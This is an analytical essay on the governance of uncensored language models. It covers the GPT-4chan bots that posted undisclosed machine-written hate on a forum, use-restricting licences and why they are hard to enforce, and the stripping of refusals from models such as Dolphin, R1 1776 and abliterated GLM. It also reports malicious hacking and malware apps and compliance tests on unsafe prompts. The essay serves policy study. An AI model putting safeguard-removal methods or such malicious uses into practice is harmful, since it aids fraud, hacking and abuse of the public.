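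*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out that the hub had no content policy for such a case and no department to enforce one. Its staff worked out their response publicly in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* on the model's page. The chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but at first he let the model stay, on condition that the card and the video carried clear warnings and the browser demo stayed off. He thought researchers could use the model to study toxic forums and find weaknesses in existing tests.

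Several users replied that if the hub was already building a gate, it should not leave the model open in the meantime. On 7 June the hub rushed out a first version of the gate and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it blocked all downloads of the model. By then it had counted more than 1,400, and several people had posted copies elsewhere.

In the same thread, one user wrote that they wanted the model for research but could not load it, even after clicking through the gate. Another replied with links to copies on two other sites, so the restriction delayed someone who had asked openly but did not stop anyone willing to use a copy.

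### The letter and Kilcher's defence

On 21 June, Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, who had also helped propose the board, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and employees of DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

Liang and Reich acknowledged that the field had no agreed norms for releasing models, but argued that its members still had to condemn clearly irresponsible conduct. Kilcher had added thousands of imitations of hateful posts to a forum linked to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before, and had hidden that a machine wrote them. Liang and Reich accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning how to detect it, but they saw no reasonable case for deploying the bot.

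Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber rather than an academic and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He thought nobody on /pol/ had suffered, because users there expect bots and abuse, and his bots were mild by the forum's standards. He had published the model so that others could reproduce his results. He repeatedly asked his critics to name a concrete harm that people could not have caused with older public models or a list of swear words.

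One result Kilcher wanted others to reproduce was GPT-4chan's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, and Kilcher said in his video that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model".

Andrey Kurenkov, the doctoral student who wrote The Gradient's account and later signed the letter, explained why the result did not show that GPT-4chan was more honest. On the multiple-choice questions, all three models did worse than random guessing because they tended to pick the misconceptions. If guessing would get 25 answers in 100 right and GPT-J gets 20, training that makes GPT-J forget some of what it has learned will push its answers towards guesswork and raise its score. Kurenkov thought that training GPT-J on random text would have raised the score even more. On questions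 that required a written answer, the test counted a true but irrelevant reply as truthful, which may have helped a model that wandered off the subject. Mellor reported that Kilcher himself admitted the benchmark might be at fault. The result was useful evidence of a flaw in the test.

### Deceiving people and publishing weights

The critics objected to two different acts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, wrote on the model's page that there was nothing wrong with building a model from 4chan posts and testing it. But she objected to Kilcher experimenting on the forum's users, many of them probably teenagers, and to him releasing the model to everyone.

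Medical researchers need consent from their subjects and approval from an ethics board. Kilcher was right that no university board had authority over him. But consent exists to protect the subject, and a teenager who argues with a bot needs the same protection whether a professor or a YouTuber runs it. Kilcher's point about marginal risk does not remove the need for consent, because other hateful posts do not give anyone permission to deceive the people who read them.

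The point is stronger for the weights, because GPT-J and the posts were both public and a skilled person could have rebuilt the model. The Gradient replied that the download spared programmers who knew little about AI this work. Kilcher maintained that the bots' code, which he had withheld, was the hard part. If both claims are true, the release removed one obstacle to automated abuse but left a larger one in place. Nobody produced evidence that anyone had used the published model to harass people, although the critics were writing only days after its release. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that it was wrong to wait for proof when the harm was so easy to foresee.

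Oakden-Rayner suggested a compromise used in medicine, where researchers who want certain patient data must register, describe their project and sign an agreement. One database also requires a course in research ethics. Kilcher had already done something similar with the records of his bots' conversations, which researchers could get by contacting him, and he could have handled the weights the same way.

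Closing access to the model probably did little to hinder research. Kurenkov listed four studies in which researchers had trained hate speech generators, mostly to improve detection, without releasing them. Scientists who wanted something like GPT-4chan could make their own with some time and computing.

Liang and Reich condemned only Kilcher's deployment of the model through bots and did not say whether he should have published the weights. This limits the letter's value as a precedent for uncensored models, because their makers usually publish the weights and leave their use to others.

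### What condemnation can do

Public condemnation works on people who need researchers' good opinion. A doctoral student who hopes to work at DeepMind or OpenAI has reason to care when employees of both sign a letter. Anonymous producers of uncensored models have less reason to care because their professional reputations are not at risk.

Kilcher was somewhere in between. He had a reputation among researchers, but also an audience outside the profession that mostly enjoyed the video. It had 143,000 views within about ten days and became the fifth most popular on his channel. He earned no advertising money from it, but condemnation is partly a reward for anyone who wants attention. Oakden-Rayner, one of the critics, received transphobic and other hateful messages after she spoke out. Kilcher condemned those messages.

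Kilcher did change course, but almost certainly not because of the letter. In an interview for The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022), published about two weeks before the letter, he said his main criticism of himself was that he had started the project at all. He promised to focus on work with a "much more positive community-outcome".

The following April, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presented a public collection of example conversations for training chatbots. More than 13,500 volunteers helped make it. Volunteers flagged hate speech for moderators to review, and their guidelines were to write polite replies and discourage illegal requests. The earlier criticism on social media may have influenced Kilcher, but neither it nor the letter excluded him from the field.

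An effect on other people's releases is harder to find. In March 2023, Liang and another signatory, Tatsunori Hashimoto, were part of the Stanford team that built Alpaca, a small chatbot based on a Meta model. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained their decision to publish the training data and a recipe that cost less than $600 to follow. They admitted that they had not designed adequate safety measures. They put a content filter and a hidden watermark on the online demo, but conceded that people could get around both once they had the weights. They asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. They later took the demo down, partly because the filter was inadequate.

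This release was more careful than Kilcher's, and the team explained its reasoning publicly. But Liang's own group still made the decision alone, less than a year after he called that practice a problem. The team hoped its precautions would help to "develop community norms", which suggests it did not think the field had them yet.

Other developers published unfiltered models under their own names. *GPT4All* (2023), which describes a family of small open models, acknowledged that malicious users might ask such models for instructions on building bioweapons. The developers released the models anyway because they also worried about leaving the technology to a few secretive research groups. The release did not go against the letter, since Liang and Reich had not objected to open release. Still, the campaign, which 360 people had joined, did not make it disreputable to publish an unfiltered model.

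The gate had a more lasting effect. Hugging Face had begun work on it before the controversy, but the complaints about GPT-4chan made it urgent. Other developers could then use the gate for their own models. Hugging Face also later wrote content rules, which it had lacked.

### What became of the review board

The board seems never to have been set up. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues including Liang and Bommasani, still described review boards as proposals. Researchers were still struggling to get access to closed models. Some applied to company programmes and never heard back, and several companies had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

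Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith. They also suggested that universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies for access. Their proposal keeps the independent vetting from the 2022 plan but drops the idea of building release norms case by case.

Open weights had also removed part of the board's purpose. Longpre and colleagues noted that many outside testers worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own machines without the risk of losing an account. Anyone who can download a model, researcher or not, can use it without sending a board a proposal. *Beyond Release*, a 2025 paper by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, still left policymakers and the organisations releasing models to weigh risks and benefits according to their own priorities.

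## Licences that forbid harmful uses

A use-restricting licence lets anyone have a model at once, without the explanation the review board would have required, provided they do not use it for any of the purposes on a list. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposals for such licences to 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) made the case for them. Many ethical guidelines for AI already existed, but they were not legally enforceable. A licence could turn the same principles into enforceable terms, and each developer could decide which uses of their own system to forbid.

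### The grant, the list and the pass-on clause

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) permit people to use, copy, alter and share a model's weights under certain conditions. The owner can set these conditions because copyright law normally reserves copying to the owner of a work. Users must avoid a list of forbidden uses, such as harassment or fraud, and anyone who shares the model or a derivative of it must impose the same list on the recipients. Copyleft software licences already passed on conditions in this way, requiring anyone who shares an altered program to keep it as free as the original.

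A basic RAIL licence leaves people free to make uncensored models and only limits what they do with them. Suppose a university releases a model under such a licence. A hobbyist removes its refusals to write crime fiction, and publishes the result with the licence's list of forbidden uses attached. The hobbyist has broken no term, because the list does not by itself forbid changes to the model. A stranger who then downloads the modified model and uses it to threaten an ex-partner does break the licence.

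### From BLOOM to Llama and Gemma

BigScience, an international coalition of researchers, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a RAIL licence, which forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", among other things. The developers of Stable Diffusion adopted a closely related licence that August. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that this licence also forbids using the model for medical advice. Their paper is the most thorough study of whether such terms would hold up in court.

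The licences spread quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that the share of models with use restrictions rose from almost nothing to over 20 per cent in the 18 months from mid-2022. They later examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1 per cent carried use restrictions and 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence. Jewitt and colleagues sorted the licences differently and put 19.0 per cent in a category for AI-specific terms.

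Large companies wrote their own versions. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* lists purposes for which users agree not to use the model or let others use it. Meta keeps the latest version of the list on a web page separate from the licence. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* also requires anyone who distributes the model to include a notice of the licence, and the name of any new model built on it must begin with "Llama". Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* worked similarly, and let people who modified Gemma add terms that did not conflict with Google's.

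The companies also used their licences to protect commercial and legal interests. Meta at first forbade people to use Llama's output to improve other language models, then lifted that ban with Llama 3.1. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies individuals and companies based in the European Union the rights to the models that handle images, whatever the intended use.

Meta also closed the gap that the hobbyist used. Its policy for Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, forbids any action "to circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and the Llama 4 policy has a similar clause. On a plain reading, producing an uncensored derivative for any purpose, including fiction or research, breaches these policies.

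### What thirty developers forbid

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which release the weights of their main models. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them forbade, and recorded which developers mentioned each use.

| Forbidden use | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
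| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

More policies name misinformation than child abuse. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm, and he may be right. But all 30 policies also forbid breaking the law, so the nine developers that do not mention harm to children still ban child abuse material, which is illegal to produce. The differences between policies matter more for lawful activities. Nine start-ups forbid political content, while Amazon, Google and Meta do not. Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users from undermining the Chinese state or the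 socialist system.

The policies also vary greatly in length. Anthropic's lists 69 uses, Meta's and Stability AI's list 44 each, and the one from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi lists six. Amazon sells access to models from seven developers, including itself, and Anthropic's policy matches each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 items. A reseller that wanted to enforce every policy would need several sets of filters.

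Developers that release model weights forbid an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those that do not. This is partly because many of them copy a standard RAIL list, and because others have no policy and are left out of the average. Klyman also suggests that developers who cannot enforce their policies against individual users lose little by forbidding more.

In practice, developers enforce many items on these lists by training the model to refuse. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid categories of harm that correspond to its use policy, so if someone removes the refusals, only the legal text remains. Some terms were only ever legal text. Developers commonly forbid unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice, yet Henderson and Lemley report that the models gave such advice when asked.

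Developers publish little about what they do when someone breaks the rules. Of 14 companies that supplied information for a set of transparency reports, ten gave some general details of enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons for a penalty. Google said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman still expects the policies to influence companies, because their lawyers avoid legal risk, and says most individuals do not want to make the forbidden material. Both points are plausible, but neither is based on measured behaviour.

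### How the terms get lost

Jewitt and colleagues found that 35.5 per cent of moves from model to application drop restrictive terms. To reach this figure, they collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025, then selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub for Python files containing the full name of any of these models. Because a programmer may mention a model in a comment without using it, they checked each file for code that ran the model. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects. They then scanned the projects' licence files and compared them with the models' terms.

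They found licence conflicts in 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a project with known licences. In 84.9 per cent of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the project a permissive one. Only 0.4 per cent of projects built on models with AI-specific licences kept such terms. The 4.2 per cent in *Don't Trust the Label* is about ten times higher but still very low. Copyleft terms usually disappeared too, but they were kept in 25.3 per cent of cases, so pass-on clauses may survive more often among programmers who already know and value them.

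A conflict isn't necessarily a breach. A project that contains only a model's name doesn't distribute the weights. The software downloads them when somebody runs it from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence, so a court might decide that the programmer had no terms to pass on. The number of conflicts also depends on how researchers interpret the licences. A European Commission tool designed for ordinary software found conflicts in only 3.2 per cent of the same links, because it has no rules for AI-specific terms. Either way, someone who uses the finished application is unlikely to see the list of forbidden uses.

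Carelessness probably explains more of this than defiance. In 86.4 per cent of the conflicts, Jewitt and colleagues found a different licence for the project that would have satisfied the model's terms. Derivative models also lose their restrictions, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* attributes this to a desire for openness that outweighs the fear of a lawsuit.

McDuff and colleagues propose helping developers discover forbidden uses through invisible marks in the model or its output and a public place to report violations. A large company might have the staff to follow up on such reports, but a university group probably would not.

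### ChatBIT and the search for enforcement

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, although there had been many suitable cases. For example, the terms of most open image generators forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, and users had made such images in large numbers.

Meta came closest to enforcement in March 2023, when it sent copyright notices to have unofficial copies of its first Llama model removed from GitHub. It gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices. Meta was trying to stop unauthorised copying rather than a harmful use.

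Closed models are easier to police than open ones. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate. For open models, San Francisco's city attorney has gone further than any developer by suing the operators of websites that used altered models to make fake nude images. The suit relied on a state law against unfair business practices instead of the models' licences.

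In the best-known breach of a use policy, six Chinese researchers adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reports that they came from three institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army, and had described the work in a paper that June. Meta's policy forbids military use and espionage, and the company replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to the policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

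The argument about marginal risk in the second half of that reply may well be right. A paper about a research tool does not show that soldiers used it, or that the researchers could not have built it on another model. But the licence evidently did not deter the researchers, who published an account of the breach under their own names.

Meta then relaxed the rule in November 2024, the month of the Reuters story, to let American government agencies use Llama for national security, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies. TechRadar reported that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin was among Meta's partners, and that Oracle was using Llama to help technicians find information in aircraft maintenance documents. The military ban had given careful American contractors a reason to wait for permission, but it had not stopped the researchers in China.

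### Why a lawsuit would be difficult

A developer that sued would first have to show that it owned a right in the model. American copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the numbers in a model, called weights, and the developer chooses only the data and the method. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights arguably fall into those categories. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright probably does not cover weights in most cases. If they are right, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy a model, and the licence's conditions become much harder to enforce.

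A contract can be valid without copyright, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. In the earlier example, the university has an agreement with the hobbyist, and the hobbyist may have one with the stranger. Klyman cites an argument that this leaves nobody to enforce the list. The university cannot sue the stranger because they have no agreement, and the hobbyist has no duty to sue. The threatened ex-partner has the best reason to sue, but she is not a party to any of the agreements. She would have to rely on the law against harassment, which protects her equally whether or not the model has a licence.

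Federal copyright law can override a contract that tries to create a private form of copyright, though American courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley think that terms against deception or election interference are more likely to survive than terms against competition, because they concern harm to the public and not just copying. A developer that objected to the removal of refusals might instead invoke the law against breaking digital locks, but the US Copyright Office said in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails does not count as breaking such a lock.

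Winning even a strong case to enforce its licence might not benefit an AI company overall, because a ruling that online terms bind everyone could be used against it. AI companies have trained their models on websites whose terms forbid automated copying, and are defending themselves against lawsuits over it.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to define the harmful uses and ban them directly. California has instead made some licence terms a legal requirement. Under its AI TransparencyAct, large providers of generative AI must put a hidden label in the content their systems produce and require licensees to keep the labelling function. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The statute gives providers a reason to enforce their licences, but Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers against relying on private terms that no court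 has yet tested.

### The open-source objection

Supporters of open-source software object to these licences even if courts would enforce them. They hold that everyone must be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. A list of forbidden purposes removes the first freedom. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accuses Meta of wrongly calling Llama open source. The organisation maintains the accepted definition of the term, and its complaint is partly about honest naming, so Meta could address that part by calling Llama something else.

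The more substantial objection is that the lists of forbidden uses can be hard to follow. Klyman found that developers write them without consulting users and that the wording can be very broad. Llama 2's policy, for example, forbids uses related to operating heavy machinery when they risk death or injury, but doesn't define "heavy machinery". Programmers also merge models, and it is unclear which rules apply when the originals have different lists. Restrictions can also accumulate, since a product assembled from ten models could have ten lists.

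Supporters of use restrictions argue that developers are entitled to a say in how others use their work. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, also favours restrictions, preferring models that are as open as possible but have a licence that rules out unethical use. A compromise would be to prohibit only a short list of acts that are already serious crimes. This would remove most of the disputes about values and wording, but it would do little more than remind users of the criminal law.

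By 2026, several leading developers had moved to permissive licences.

| Models | Licence | Does the licence list forbidden uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 (Google) | Google's own | Yes |
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI, 2025) | MIT | No |
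| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | No |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that allow any use. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change to a standard licence as a matter of clarity, since developers no longer have to study Google's own terms. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a home computer. Meta still tells people who adapt its older Llama models to follow Llama's licence and use policy.

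Competition probably encouraged the change. Klyman had predicted that developers seeking many business customers would avoid use policies, because a cautious legal department might recommend a model without one. Customers now have many alternatives. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been ahead of the best Western one if two American models had not been announced that week.

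The new licences remove a rule that few makers of uncensored models had reason to fear. Building a chatbot for sexual gratification broke Google's terms for Gemma 3 but does not break the Gemma 4 licence, although laws against abusive material still apply.

### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers sometimes have to do what a use policy forbids, such as asking a model for malware to find out whether it can write code that works, or removing a model's refusals and comparing the two versions to measure how much protection the refusals provide. The Chameleon clause makes no exception for a researcher who removes the safeguards in a closed laboratory and deletes the altered model afterwards. Klyman notes that some developers of research models may leave out use restrictions because they could deter this kind of testing.

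Licences that forbid harmful uses mainly burden people who follow rules. A university has lawyers who read licences, and its researchers publish under their own names, so a breach would be easy to prove. Neither is true of an anonymous uploader. If a licence leads a research group to abandon a study of how easily Llama's refusals can be removed, the uncensored versions stay online and the public knows less about them.

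Nobody has counted the studies that researchers abandoned or never began because of a licence. Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, but their clearest example concerns Midjourney, a hosted service. The company threatened to make users pay if their copyright infringement cost it money, while researchers were testing whether image generators would infringe copyright. It dropped the wording after the researchers complained.

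Researchers have more freedom in practice with open weights. Henderson has co-written several studies of how easily safeguards fail, and such work appears regularly at major conferences, so the licences have not stopped this research. They are more likely to discourage cautious institutions and junior researchers without legal advice, whose decisions not to proceed leave no public record.

The restrictions can also hinder other research and services. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands, which Meta could plausibly treat as a forbidden use of heavy machinery. Bans on content about illegal drugs may hinder organisations that help drug users reduce their risks. These groups can ask the developer for permission, as a large defence contractor would, but they have much less influence over the decision.

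Better drafting could solve much of this problem. A developer could forbid people to remove safeguards only when they do so to cause one of the listed harms, or could add an exception for testing under reasonable precautions. The original RAIL approach already comes close to this, because it restricts harmful uses but lets people alter the model. Malicious users could use an exception as an excuse, but this would make little difference for those who would ignore the licence anyway.

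## The makers of uncensored language models and their own rules

People who make uncensored models publish their own norms in essays, model cards and product descriptions. The best-known statement is Eric Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. Hartford, who makes the Dolphin series of language models, wrote it because many people were asking how he had made his altered versions of other developers' chatbots.

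### Hartford's argument

Many open chatbots of the time were trained on ChatGPT conversations, so they picked up its refusals. Hartford thought those refusals reflected American popular culture, American law and a progressive political outlook, and he saw no reason for everyone else's models to share them. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote, and his examples included Democrats and Republicans, Christians and Muslims.

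He also argued that refusals get in the way of lawful uses. A novelist may need a villain who tortures people, adults may want erotic role-play, and someone may want to know how a bomb works without wanting to build one. He added that because he owns his computer, a program running on it should answer his questions instead of arguing with him.

His remaining argument, composability, is more original. He wrote that anyone who wants to give a model their own values has to start from one that follows instructions but has no values trained into it. In principle, a religious school and a sexual-health clinic could both add their own limits to the same uncensored model. But the school could add its limits to an ordinary model just as well, and the clinic needs only the refusals about sex removed. If the clinic starts from a model with no refusals at all, it has to rebuild the ones about weapons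 and fraud itself.

Hartford conceded that refusals are good in a popular chatbot that anyone can reach through a website. Under his norm, the maker supplies a model without refusals, whoever offers it to the public adds safeguards, and users are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. The car is an awkward example, since most countries require drivers to pass a test and carry insurance.

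He later asked GPT-4 for counter-arguments because he expected them to be more civil than those of his human critics, and he published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He found some validity on both sides but concluded that his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct".

### The advice on the Dolphin cards

Hartford's model card for *Dolphin 2.2 70b* turns the essay into instructions. It warns that the model will comply with unethical requests, advises anyone who offers it as a service to add an "alignment layer" first, and makes users responsible for what they create. When Hartford announced the series in 2023, he imagined people adding their own values to the model with small add-on files. The card for a later version, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, tells users to set the guidelines in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives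 before a conversation begins. A system prompt takes minutes to write, but whoever writes it can also delete it, so it can restrain a company's customers but not the company itself.

Distributors also tend to pass the advice on without anybody having to act on it. OpenRouter's page for *Dolphin Llama 3 70B* repeats that the model "requires an external alignment layer for ethical use". OpenRouter's customers are programmers who build models into their own products, so it is up to them to add that layer.

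No one has counted how many of these programmers add safeguards. 10a Labs found that 499 of the 1,643 GitHub applications in its survey used Dolphin models, more than used any other family. One GitHub user built two of the Dolphin applications, a hacking assistant and a malware generator, without altering the model further. The prompts and design made them malicious, so this user put instructions for attacking computers in the layer where Hartford wants safeguards.

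The norm has no penalty for such a user. Hartford's group, now called Quixi AI, has core values that include integrity, freedom and "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American right to bear arms. The values include helping the community but don't cover people outside it whom a user might harm.

### R1 1776 and state censorship

Some refusals protect a government instead of the public. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 avoids subjects that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, even when it runs on a user's own computer. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger this censorship. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored 13.4 per cent of the same prompts, a much lower rate than R1's. Because the censorship is in R1's weights, somebody has to alter the model before it will give users a straight answer about the Tiananmen Square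 massacre.

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 to remove its censorship and called the result R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then gathered 40,000 prompts about them, removed those containing personal information, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* reports a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and language models judged whether the new version evaded the question. The new version's scores in mathematics and reasoning matched those of the original.

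Perplexity calls the new answers unbiased, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose exactly where they came from. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, a user called iliang complained that the model still took Beijing's side when asked in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. The quoted reasoning mentioned Taiwan's own government, army and elections, so this single example suggests a remaining bias rather than a refusal to answer.

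Even someone who dislikes uncensored models can accept R1 1776 fairly easily, because a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen does not make anyone easier to defraud. Perplexity followed much of the checklist for uncensored models: it named the original model, stated a purpose that required the change, and published test results under its own name. However, the model card gives no results for R1's other refusals, so readers cannot tell whether R1 1776 is also more willing than R1 to help with a weapon.

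### The limits that sellers set

Companies that sell access to uncensored models can enforce their own rules, unlike people who give the weights away. Abliteration.ai, a start-up named after a common way of removing refusals, launched a commercial uncensored version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. Z.AI had released the original model's weights earlier that month.

Abliteration.ai sells the model for security work that other models refuse, such as simulating attacks. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company's models do not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot produce images or video. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* says that customers can switch on a moderation layer with their own rules. The company was also working on ways to prevent violence, but had not yet introduced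 robust identity checks.

The company's case is weaker because it does not check its customers' identities. Its co-founder told SC Media that the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to hack the hospital could both give that reason for buying access, and a seller that does not verify its customers cannot easily tell them apart. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that an American company was commercialising dangerous capabilities without any oversight. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, feared a grey market where companies could buy what the main developers will not sell.

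Sellers also set different limits. Venice.ai, the company that commissioned the altered model with 73 repackaged copies, sells uncensored text models alongside mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini. 10a Labs found two sexual image generators in Venice.ai's catalogue, while Abliteration.ai offers none. A customer who dislikes one seller's limits can therefore go to another.

### Two censuses and what they counted

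For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models with words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered" in their names, tags or model cards. The search found 8,608 repositories (the hub's term for a model's page and files) in 1,303 accounts by September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one popular ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads, and the hub held more than two million models. The keywords also included "roleplay", so the count probably contains some models that people had adapted for storytelling without removing any refusals.

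Sokhansanj then tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests without any trick to get around a refusal. A language model, GPT-5, sorted the replies, and its verdict on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7 per cent of 300 sampled cases. The judging was therefore reliable, but the averages of 80.0 and 19.2 per cent need some care:

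- Sokhansanj did not draw the 20 models at random. The selection favoured large, recent models from each family, so 80 per cent is not an estimate for all 8,608.
- One unaltered model complied with 39 per cent of the prompts. Without it, the average for the other four is about 14 per cent.
- Partial answers counted as compliance, and nobody checked whether the advice would work.
- Some prompts tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability. A model that answers those may be doing what R1 1776 does.

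These points cannot account for such a wide gap. On requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a similar result from a pilot test of terrorist misuse, in which altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left.

10a Labs searched with more terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3 per cent as false hits. The remaining 12,360 repositories were 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets. Nobody compared a sample of GPT-5's decisions with human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. GPT-5 did well in Sokhansanj's test, but there it judged whether replies complied, which is easier than judging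 what a poorly documented model is for.

The same weakness affects the finding that 25 per cent of the GitHub applications are explicitly malicious. 10a Labs put 411 applications in this group, which it defined as those designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. A tool for testing a client's network with permission could easily be counted as "hacking". If a tenth of the 411 were misclassified, the share would drop to about 22.5 per cent, though some of the 1,232 applications that 10a Labs called ambiguous may also be malicious. Most of the applications in the full set also seem obscure, since they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, or roughly seven each.

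### Evidence of criminal use

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at crime. They started with 1,218 known uncensored models and used records of ancestry and training data to find others. For example, a model trained from an uncensored parent on toxic data was probably uncensored too. This method identified 11,598 models, and a random check of 84 found no mistakes.

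Their definition, which covers any model without proper safeguards, is much broader than Sokhansanj's. The most popular model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model that its developer published for others to build on. Other counts differ for similar reasons. ThreatDown, a security company, counted only models whose publishers tag them as free of guardrails, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) used a similar method.

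| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, to September 2025 | Language models found by keyword | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets | 12,360 |
| ThreatDown, 2026 | Models that their publishers tag as lacking guardrails | More than 6,000 |
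| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models with similar tags | More than 6,500 |

Lin and colleagues then searched for people using the models. They found 52 web applications that ran on them, 229 projects on GitHub, and 32 listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell, and shared scripts for building them. Some role-play applications produced sexual content involving children. One web application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. At least 25.5 per cent of the open-source models behind the web applications were being used in violation of their licences.

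The forum listings are good evidence that some criminals want these models, but there are only 32 of them, and they don't show how much crime the models made possible. Lin and colleagues also counted sexual role-play and storytelling among the "cybercriminal" activities they studied. That label is right for material about children, but it also covers adults writing other sexual fiction, which Hartford lists as a legitimate use and which is legal in many countries.

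### What a takedown leaves behind

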